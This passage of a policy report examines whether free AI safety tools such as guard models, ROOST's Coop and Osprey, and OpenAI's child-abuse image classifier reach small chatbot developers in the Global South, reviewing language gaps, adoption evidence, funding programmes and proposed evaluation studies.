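The paper lists six specialists in Tamil, six in Swahili, five in Maghrebi Arabic and three in Quechua, which adds up to 20, two short of its total of 22. Fifteen of the 22 were native speakers. Thirteen worked at universities, and others worked at Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, moderation suppliers or local start-ups. Half of the 22 were affiliated with Western institutions and lived in North America or Europe.

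Money for labelling was a common problem. A Quechua researcher said that experts and community members were willing to help for free, but the team couldn't rush volunteers, so labelling anything took months. Other teams relied on undergraduates to label hate speech and had no mental-health support for them. When a Quechua linguist's group approached Google about better translation, Google proposed that they volunteer.

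Speaking a language isn't always enough to moderate or label content in it. One participant's company gave Kenyan moderators content in Swahili dialects they didn't know. Three native speakers can also agree on a label and all be wrong about a harm that none of them has experienced. A Tamil researcher's team included activists, gender scholars and survivors of harassment, who recognised "shuttlecock" as an insult to Muslim women who wear burkas. They also saw comments like "you are my sweetheart" as part of a pattern of harassment. The researcher expected that hired gig workers, who are usually men, would call those comments harmless.

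Participants also had trouble with software and hardware. Common tokenizers, which split text into pieces for a model, often cut long Quechua words in the wrong places. One specialist got much better results from a tokenizer designed around the language's grammar. Tools that identify languages confused mixed Tamil-English text with mixed Kannada-English text, so people spent part of the labelling budget sorting texts. Swahili engineers couldn't buy GPUs in Kenya or Tanzania, so they got access through contacts in the United States.

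Slang also changes between tests. A Swahili researcher recalled that people spread ethnic hatred during Kenya's 2007–08 election crisis with the word "madoadoa" (spots), but that in 2022 they used a phrase from a popular song, "sipangwi" (I am not told what to do). Social media companies have since closed much of the access outsiders used to follow these changes. A developer whose chatbot is already running can learn from the chatbot's messages if somebody reads them.

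Shahid and colleagues found participants partly through referrals, so the interviews can't show how common each problem is. Participants were mostly building tools for social media, using models such as mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa that are now several years old. Larger models handle many of these languages better, but small guard models that are cheap to run, such as CREST, often still come from the same family. A coding agent could write a better language sorter or help adapt a tokenizer, but it wouldn't provide money to pay the Quechua volunteers.

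### OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier

Developers without reviewers can't get access to some tools. OpenAI announced a classifier for child sexual abuse images on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. It estimates whether an image shows abuse, even if nobody has catalogued the image, and separately flags images that AI may have generated. Approved organisations can use it for free through OpenAI's API but can't download it, so it isn't strictly an open safety tool, and OpenAI could withdraw it.

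To get approval, an organisation needs a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes Coop as the only free tool for doing both.

ROOST's *NCMEC Reporting* describes how Coop is used to report child abuse images to NCMEC. Coop can compare each upload with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and a classifier checks for new ones. When either finds something, Coop identifies the account and gathers everything it has posted on the platform into a single case. A reviewer chooses the type of incident, classifies each file by the child's stage of development and the severity of the abuse, and adds labels, such as whether the image looks AI-generated. Coop then writes the report, sends it to NCMEC and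 retries if the connection fails.

Building all this from scratch could take a small team months. With Coop, the team still has to do several things itself:

- It has to register with NCMEC and obtain login details for the reporting service. Fingerprint matching needs a separate set.
- It should build a connection that supplies the suspect's email and internet addresses. Without one, the report may contain little more than an account number. If the connection returns an incomplete answer, Coop won't send the report.
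- It has to arrange for the storage of evidence, which Coop doesn't handle. US law can require platforms to keep it for a year.
- It needs legal advice, because possessing these images is a crime in most countries. A start-up in Nairobi or Dhaka has to find out whether its staff may view and store them, and whether it must also report to the police at home. ROOST's instructions cover only the American side.

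A coding agent can help with the two connections and the storage, but the review needs trained people, preferably at least two so that one can take leave. Coop allows only administrators, moderation managers and child-safety moderators to open these cases. By default, it blurs images, shows them in greyscale and mutes videos. This makes the work less distressing, but reviewers still have to judge the same material.

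Better software reduces this work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so reviewers would look at 480 fewer images.

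Among early users, reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, and at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures measure different things on different services, so a start-up can't use either to plan its staffing. It would do better to run the classifier for a week or two and count the flags.

### A test that developers can't repeat

OpenAI (2026) also published a model card for the classifier, a document that explains how a model works and how well it did in tests. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) highlighted the card's finding that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

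This matters a lot to African developers, since most of the children pictured on their platforms may be Black. The figures may not apply exactly, because the test used American racial categories and NCMEC's past cases. With a text guard model, the team in Kisumu could check this by collecting 200 local messages. But it can't legally collect a test set of child abuse images, so it has to rely on what OpenAI publishes or on a body with lawful access to such images.

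Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* warns that teams without such figures set thresholds wrongly and put reviewers in the wrong places. An African platform that knew about the gap could choose a lower threshold and accept more false alarms, if it had people to review them. It could also rely more on user reports. Neither would fully make up for a classifier that misses so many images.

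ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. Two of Rodriguez's four co-authors, François and Juliet Shen, hold senior posts at ROOST, which works with OpenAI on the classifier. All five praised OpenAI for disclosing the gap and called on it to investigate the causes. Makers of rival classifiers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether theirs do better. ROOST has started its own research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into how accurate these tools are.

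### Public testing bodies

Governments could do some of the testing once for everybody, through AI safety institutes. According to Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, India announced one on 30 January 2025 for research that uses Indian datasets and reflects the country's languages and social conditions. Singapore's institute, part of the Digital Trust Centre, prioritizes multilingual safety testing and safeguards for AI in public services. The Centre for Communication Governance's survey of existing and upcoming institutes, *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, also covers Brazil and Kenya.

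Kenya and Singapore belong to an international network of institutes that countries launched in Seoul in May 2024. India and Brazil aren't among the ten members that Sengupta lists. The network coordinates technical tests and shares methods between governments. In December 2025, it became the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. Sengupta calls Kenya's membership significant symbolic progress but notes concerns that shared tests may not reflect the range of languages and cultures in which people use AI.

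A network test of the most advanced models could help a small developer choose a chatbot to build on, but it wouldn't show whether Shieldstral can apply the farm company's policy to messages in Luo. To test that, the developer needs labelled messages in Luo, code to run the test and perhaps a sample policy. These are the things to look for on an institute's website. An institute that publishes them can help every start-up in the country without meeting each one.

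The labelling would be affordable. Three speakers could each label the same 1,000 messages in a combined 50 hours, at a minute per label. Ten languages would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person. Collecting natural messages with the users' permission would probably cost more. The institute should also keep some of the messages private, as Gray Swan does, and test guard models on them itself.

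Institutes may still spend their money on something else. The Centre for Communication Governance warns that institutes in the Global South may have limited resources, and that governments elsewhere have been shifting their attention from safety to innovation. An institute with a handful of researchers might have to choose between testing advanced models, which keeps it useful to the network, and building test sets in local languages, which would help small developers more.

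### A trial with small teams

Funders could measure how much expertise a small team needs. They could recruit about 300 teams in countries such as Kenya, India and Brazil, each with a working chatbot and no safety specialist. Every team would get the same guard model, a starter policy and a server. The teams would then be randomly split into three equal groups. The first would get nothing more, the second would get a good coding agent, and the third would get the agent and 20 hours with someone who speaks their users' language and has written and tested safety policies.

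After six months, the researchers would check which teams still had a safeguard running and whether anyone was reading the flags. They would test each safeguard on 200 harmful and 200 harmless local messages that the teams had never seen. With about 95 teams in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of teams with a working safeguard.

If teams with only an agent did as well as teams with a specialist, the people who expect free release to be enough would be right that developers don't need specialist staff, as long as agents stay cheap. If agents got safeguards running quickly but teams with a specialist missed far less harm, funders should pay for specialists. If most safeguards worked but nobody reviewed what they flagged, the best investment might be a review service shared by many small developers, with staff who speak their users' languages.

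## Who uses the tools, and what support programmes have added

Makers of open safety tools usually report downloads because they are much easier to count than working safeguards. A downloaded guard model runs on the developer's own machine, so its maker can't see whether the developer connected it to a chatbot or tried it once and stopped using it.

### What download counts measure

In December 2025, an image filter from FalconsAI that detects sexual content was the second most downloaded model on Hugging Face, with 90.5 million downloads a month. Chang, Jernite and Shen cite this in *Open Collaboration in Action* as a sign that developers need safety models, but the figure is far higher than the number of developers who could want an image filter. Most of these downloads probably come from software that fetches a fresh copy whenever a server starts.

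OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had just over 40,000 monthly downloads at the time, about six weeks after its release. Sixty servers that each downloaded it once an hour would produce 43,200 downloads in 30 days, so the total could come from one busy company or from thousands of curious people.

ROOST (2026) reports that by 13 September 2026, 2,057 unique "cloners" had copied the code for Coop, ROOST's review console, 20,107 times, or about ten times each. Only 942 unique visitors had looked at the project's page. People normally look at a project before they copy it, so many of the cloners were probably automated systems, such as those that test software after every change. The totals may also count a person again each time they return on another day.

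Download counts can also understate use. A developer who gets gpt-oss-safeguard through Ollama, or uses a volunteer's compressed version, doesn't appear in the count for OpenAI's original. One copy can protect a service with a million users. None of these figures shows which countries the downloads came from.

Researchers also add to the counts. AfriGuard and UbuntuGuard ran many guard models on African languages, which was useful but didn't protect any chatbot's users.

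### Named adopters

A named adopter is better evidence than a download, because somebody can check what the adopter does with the tool. The table covers three users of Osprey (ROOST's rules engine) and one user of Coop. The Osprey figures come from ROOST's slides at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, and from ROOST's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*.

| Adopter | Based in | Tool | Reported use or result |
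|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | United States | Osprey | Processes far more events than Bluesky |
| Bluesky | United States | Osprey | 45 million events a day; 22 new rules a month, up from 13; about $70,000 a year saved on data storage |
| Matrix | United Kingdom | Osprey | Brings safety tools to a decentralised messaging network |
| Kyodo | – | Coop | 19 child-safety threats caught in two weeks, for $260 a month |

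Discord created Osprey and donated it to ROOST, so its use of the tool doesn't show that releasing it attracted anyone. Bluesky is an outside adopter, but it already had safety engineers and a set of rules, which one of the engineers describes simply moving over to Osprey. Bluesky's yearly saving on storage alone would pay Kyodo's bill for 22 years.

Of the four, Kyodo is the closest to being a small developer. ROOST says Kyodo's bill is 60% lower than it would have been with the alternatives, which implies those would have cost about $650 a month.

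Discord's *How ROOST Is Advancing Online Safety* reports that open safety tools reach more than 360 million users across several platforms. This figure counts the platforms' users, and a few large companies could account for nearly all of them. Funders can also learn little from it about guard models, since neither Osprey nor Coop is one.

According to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), Coop began as Cove, a hosted product that a start-up sold to companies including Notion. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025, but other organisations couldn't run it themselves, so ROOST spent several months rebuilding it and released the first version in February 2026. If ROOST had only published Cove's code under a free licence, few small teams could have used it.

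On 9 November 2026, the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open technology for development, added Coop to its registry. The listing may help governments and donors find the tool, but it isn't evidence that they use it.

None of these sources gives the share of small developers with a working guard model, in the Global South or elsewhere. The documentation of regional chatbots could help in estimating it, if readers distinguish between three uses of a guard model. A team may use one to clean its training data, to test a finished chatbot, or to check messages in a live service, and only the last of these protects users while they talk to the chatbot.

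Surveys could cover developers who publish no documentation. *Closing the Adoption Gap*, by Kapur and Rosenberg, combines interviews, surveys and case studies to examine why people in the Global South use AI less than its abilities would allow. It covers AI in general, but a study of guard models could use the same methods to ask which model a team runs, on which messages, and who reviews the messages it flags.

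### The Trusted AI Commons

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 produced the most ambitious plan for sharing safety tools between countries. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers of the final declaration. The declaration recognises the development of a "voluntary and non-binding" Trusted AI Commons, a shared platform for tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can adapt.

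Varsha Radhakrishnan describes the framework for the Commons in a commentary for CPPR, an Indian policy research centre. According to the framework, countries broadly agree on the principles of responsible AI but lack ways to put them into practice and have uneven access to "resources, technical support, and institutional capacity". This is close to the view that free tools need money, training and institutions to support them.

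The remedy, the Commons, is closer to the view that releasing tools is enough. It is meant to be an open repository of evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments, bias-reduction methods and frameworks for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and volunteers contribute the material. The team in Kisumu could find a test suite there but would still need a Swahili speaker to label messages.

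By February 2026, UNICEF and 22 countries, including Brazil, Nigeria, Singapore and the UK, had endorsed the Commons. The United States endorsed the summit declaration but not the Commons.

To help fill the repository, the OECD and its partners invited people anywhere in the world to submit open-source tools by 31 March 2026. They offered to feature selected tools in the OECD's online catalogue and promote them on social media. That publicity may be enough for a company that has already finished a tool, but it doesn't pay for a university group in Dakar to write documentation or fix bugs.

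The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is running, and anyone can search it. Recent entries include a Norwegian framework for attacking AI systems in several languages, which works with models on the developer's own machine, and a Colombian web application that assesses how well an organisation governs its AI. Other entries have little to do with safeguards, such as a guide to everyday AI use from Greece and software that looks for unusual water use in Amazon's buildings.

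The catalogue carries a disclaimer that the OECD and its member countries do not vet or endorse the tools, so developers have to do their own checks. This is a serious limitation for guard models, because even a tool from a reputable maker can fail almost completely in a new setting, as Nvidia's NeMoGuard did in African languages.

It is unclear whether the Commons has a working platform yet. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of the summit's results, includes the framework document but no repository. The OECD's catalogue would be a reasonable place to start in the meantime. The most useful addition would be a page for each guard model with its error rates by language and the test messages used to measure them.

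### India's safety projects

IndiaAI, the government agency that runs India's national AI programme, also pays for new tools. It opened its second round of safety projects on 10 December 2024 and announced the results ten months later. Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions* (2025) reports more than 400 proposals from universities, start-ups, research organisations and civil society, of which IndiaAI chose five.

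Three of the five projects detect deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio made with AI. Indian Institutes of Technology lead all three, and the forensic service of Himachal Pradesh is a partner in one. In the fourth project, Digital Futures Lab and the data company Karya are evaluating gender bias in language models for agriculture and plan to publish benchmarks. In the fifth, the IT company Globals ITES is working with an institute in Dharwad to build Anvil, a tool for finding security weaknesses in generative AI.

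The agriculture project is the most relevant to the farm-advice chatbot, whose developer could use the benchmarks to check whether women get worse advice than men. The benchmarks wouldn't help the developer decide how the chatbot should answer a question about swallowing weedkiller. Anvil could help a developer find prompts that get around a guard model, but somebody would still have to fix the problem.

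The announcement gives no funding amounts and came too early to report results. The five projects should increase the supply of tools and tests, but whether small developers use them will depend on the same things as for any other free tool. IndiaAI also offers computing, and Radhakrishnan says it had provided more than 38,000 GPUs by the time of the summit. Small guards need little computing, so for most chatbots the choice of projects matters more than the number of GPUs.

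### The Global South Network and the African hub

At the same summit, civil society groups launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists 15 member organisations, including ROOST, Karya and the Masakhane African Languages Hub. The founders are Digital Futures Lab, the Global Center, a research centre at IIT Madras, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps.

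The network's main purpose is to produce evidence about AI where people use it. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) describes five projects planned for its first year:

- benchmarks that test AI in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
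- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- an assessment of whether AI systems for health information meet doctors' needs

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at the launch that applies to the team in Kisumu. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A chatbot that takes the phrase literally could miss an emergency. A guard model that reads a literal English translation would probably miss it too, because "thrown away water" doesn't sound dangerous. A benchmark with a few hundred such phrases in several languages would be very useful to small health services.

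Abhishek Singh of IndiaAI said at the launch that identifying risks isn't enough without technical tools and benchmarks to address them. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras worried about duplication, because several other AI safety networks were starting at about the same time. He wanted them to coordinate and work on problems that cross borders. Test sets are a good candidate for joint work because languages such as Swahili are spoken in several countries. Separate networks could easily pay for the same Swahili labels twice and fund none for Luo.

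Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) announced a Global South AI Safety Report, led by Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate. The report will cover how people build, use and maintain AI systems, classify the harms that follow, and identify gaps in existing safety frameworks. The network hopes to publish the first edition before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. If the writers asked developers which guard models they run, the report could supply some of the missing evidence on use.

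The Global Center also runs the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the University of Cape Town. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the UK's Foreign Office fund the hub with a multi-year grant. The hub plans research, policy work and hands-on training. Its first major project records AI-related harms to women and girls with help from community organisations.

The Center's best-documented result so far comes from a separate free online course on responsible AI. The Center planned for 200 people and expanded the first intake to more than 1,000 when demand exceeded places. That is good evidence of interest, but the figure counts registrations, and many people who register for free online courses never finish them. The course covers law, ethics, regulation and social effects, so it could help somebody decide what a safety policy should allow in Kenya. Choosing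 a threshold or testing a guard model would take different training.

### The Masakhane African Languages Hub

Funders have announced far more money for African language data. Devex's *Donors commit 10M to include African languages in AI models* reports that donors pledged $10 million and that the Masakhane community was in talks about becoming a centre for the work. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) reports that the resulting hub opened a call in January 2026 for datasets in 50 languages, with backing from Google.org, the Gates Foundation, and the British and Canadian agencies that fund the African safety hub.

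Its next call, LINGUA Africa, offered grants of $50,000 to $250,000. HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026) reports that projects could also receive up to $400,000 in cloud computing credits from Microsoft and Google. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reported in August that the hub chose 26 projects from more than 800 applications. The applications came from 64 countries, and 85% were from Africa. Some winners get money and computing, and others get only computing, so the cash comes to less than the $6.5 million that 26 grants of $250,000 would total.

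Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists all the winning projects, which cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages. None of the projects has AI safety or moderation in its title. However, the subject isn't clear from two of the titles, "RADA" and "Sasa", and other projects may include safety work that isn't in their titles. Five of the 26 lead organisations are based outside Africa, in the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates.

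These projects can still help guard models, which work poorly in languages with little text. A university in Senegal is collecting speech and text in Wolof. Makerere University in Uganda is recording speech about maternal and child health in Luganda, Dholuo and three other languages. Recorded speech helps text-based guards less directly than written text does, mostly through its transcripts.

The grants will also create new services that need safeguards. One project is a Kinyarwanda tutor for community health workers, another offers telemedicine in Krio, and a third helps women and girls in Malawi get access to justice. A woman who describes violence to the Malawi service may be in danger, and the team needs a way to notice and respond. Support for language technology can therefore increase the need for safeguards faster than the supply.

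The Masakhane African Languages Hub lists data, research, innovation and stronger institutions as its priorities, and its plan doesn't mention safety tools. But people from the wider Masakhane community built AfriGuard with other grants, so the community has the skills. The hub could ask every project that builds a chatbot to produce a safety test as well. Labelling 1,000 messages for the test would take 50 hours and cost $1,000 at an assumed $20 an hour, or 2% of the smallest cash grant. Collecting the messages would cost extra.

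The winners are unlikely to lack computing power. Credits of $400,000 would pay for a GPU machine at $734 a month for 45 years, though cloud credits usually expire long before that. Even a project with $4,000 in credits could run the machine for five months.

### ROOST's events and guides

ROOST aims its support more directly at people who want to use guard models. On 8 December 2025, it held a hackathon in San Francisco with Hugging Face and OpenAI. Chang and colleagues report that 75 people from technology companies, universities, nonprofits and other fields attended. OpenAI offered selected participants up to $50,000 in API credits. Split equally among all 75 people, the full amount would have been about $667 each.

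Hackathon participants worked on safety policies, tests of open models, or real applications. One team, with humanitarian aid in mind, examined what happens when the policy or the message isn't in English. Another built an assistant for reviewing users' appeals, and a third looked for signs of distress in transcribed speech. The account describes projects and enthusiasm but includes no information on who was still using a model months later. Attending would also be expensive for a developer from Dhaka, because the event was in one of the world's most expensive cities. ROOST said it wanted to hold more hackathons around the world in 2026.

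Online events are easier to attend. ROOST's October 2026 workshop on testing policies, described in the previous section, required no travel or software. It started at noon in New York, which is 7 p.m. in Nairobi and 10 p.m. in Dhaka. ROOST also offered a policy to participants who didn't have one, and promised to share anonymous observations from the session if participants agreed. Those observations could show which rules confuse beginners most often, and therefore what a starter policy should explain.

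The same month, ROOST and Musubi published a free guide to choosing a guard model. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) presents it alongside PolicyLM, a dynamic guard model with 1.7 billion parameters that can score a message for several categories at once. The guide lists questions to ask about a model, including how accurate it is on the developer's own policy and what it costs to run, and gives worked examples. This helps a team ask the right questions, but a team without labelled messages still can't measure a model's accuracy on its own policy.

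### UN and Chinese offers

Governments and international bodies also offer AI support beyond safety. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes a May 2025 agreement between China, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN and six Gulf states to cooperate on data security and shared skills programmes. A skills programme would help people use guard models if it taught them to write policies and test those policies on local messages, but would help much less if it only taught them to use chatbots at work.

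The UN Development Programme's shared GPU units supply computing power for training and testing. China also contributes through companies such as Alibaba, which publishes Qwen3Guard for anyone to download.

Civil society groups have asked the UN for more. According to Digital Futures Lab's summary, the Global South Network's submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance calls for safety infrastructure designed for local conditions and evaluators independent of industry. Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026) more broadly demands AI development led by the Global South and based on human rights. The network's request is more useful to a small developer because a funder could act on it directly, for example by paying a university to test guard models in Luganda every year.

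### Which shortages the programmes address

The table sorts the main programmes by the shortage they mostly address. "Evaluators" covers the people, tests and methods needed to find out whether a system is safe.

| Shortage | Programme | What it supplies | Counted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | UNDP's shared GPU units | Machines for training and testing | – |
| Language data | LINGUA Africa | Cash and cloud credits for data, models and services | 26 projects chosen from over 800 |
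| Skills | ROOST's events and guide | Practice with policies and open models | 75 people at the hackathon |
| Skills | Global Center's free course | Teaching on law, ethics and policy | Over 1,000 registered |
| Skills | China, ASEAN and Gulf agreement | Shared skills programmes | – |
| Evaluators | Trusted AI Commons | A planned repository of tools and benchmarks | 22 countries and UNICEF endorsed it |
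| Evaluators | IndiaAI's safety projects | New detection and testing tools | Five projects chosen from over 400 |
| Evaluators | Global South Network | Benchmarks, incident data and a safety report | 15 members |
| Evaluators | African safety hub | Research, policy work and training | – |

Some programmes belong in more than one row. LINGUA Africa provides a lot of computing, and the network's multilingual benchmarks will also be language data.

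The last column counts applications, participants and endorsements, which show that a programme reached people. A funder who wants safer chatbots needs to know how many teams have a guard model running and how much harm those models miss, and none of the counts measures either.

The table also has no row for reviewers. Better language data and tests can help a guard model catch more harm, and more computing power can let a team check more messages. A useful response also requires a crisis line to call and people to read the flagged messages, and these programmes do little to provide either. Grants for health or legal services could pay for some of this work if recipients budget for it.

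### Whether the commitments are too thin

In *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, Research ICT Africa, the policy group where Orembo works, calls the governance commitments in the summit's declaration "minimal and operationally thin". It says the declaration leaves open how countries will close gaps in infrastructure, computing and funding, and that the summit created no new coalition of middle powers.

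The point about funding is stronger. Volunteers can list tools without much money, but someone has to pay for servers, labels and repairs. The complaint about coalitions is less convincing for safety tools, because the 22 countries that endorsed the Commons could become a working coalition if they contributed staff or data.

Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, argue that in addition to openness, a commons needs rules for running it, a say for the communities that supply the material, and some return to them. Otherwise, small countries may spend their resources on data and tests that mainly help large AI companies improve their products. They want governments to pay for the upkeep of open-source software, as Germany does through its Sovereign Tech Agency.

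This applies especially to safety tests. If the team in Kisumu published 1,000 labelled Swahili messages, any AI company could train its guard model on them. The model might get better at Swahili, which would help the team, but the messages would no longer be a fair test of it. The team would have to collect new ones, and wouldn't be paid for either set. A Commons could avoid this by keeping part of each test private and charging companies to run their models on it.

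Radhakrishnan shares some of these doubts. She warns that a repository with no binding agreement to audit real systems may fail to produce AI that people trust. But she also makes the best case for the voluntary approach, which let nearly 100 countries take part in the summit without agreeing on a single set of rules. Shared benchmarks could help a country like Nigeria or Tanzania check whether an AI system is fair before the government buys it, which is a real gain where no such check would otherwise happen.

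Both sides could be right about different users. A government with a few technical staff can benefit from a free benchmark straight away, while a start-up with nobody to spare benefits much less. Amir Banifatemi of the IT company Cognizant also said at the network's launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". If he is right, some developers who could run a guard model won't, even with a grant. Government buyers could change that by asking for test results before they sign a contract, so the network's work on procurement may affect use more than another catalogue would.

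### How to find out whether support raises use

The first step is to survey the organisations that applied to LINGUA Africa. They are a good group to ask because there are more than 800 of them, and many build or plan to build services in African languages. If 400 replied and 20% had a working guard model, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. Applicants are probably more capable than the average developer, so the share among all small developers would probably be lower. Respondents should also give a short demonstration, because some teams will report safeguards that no longer work.

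The second step is to compare teams with and without support. A funder could follow the 26 LINGUA Africa winners and the 26 applicants who came closest to winning. With groups that small, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in use from 20% to 55%, but it could easily miss a smaller one. IndiaAI's five projects are far too few for such a comparison.

A future round could do better by choosing at random among applicants who are good enough to fund. If 200 teams qualified and the funder had money for 100, the study could compare the two groups of 100 and detect a rise from 20% to 38%. The teams not chosen would be no worse off than they are now, since most applicants already get nothing. The funder could offer them support the following year, which would also give them a reason to stay in the study.

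In both groups, researchers should measure whether a guard model is checking live messages, how much harm it misses in the users' own language, and whether anyone acts on what it flags. They should measure this during the funding and again a year after it ends. Many teams can keep a server running on free credits, so if the difference between the groups disappears when the credits expire, that would mean the programme had paid for a year of safeguards without making the teams able to maintain them.
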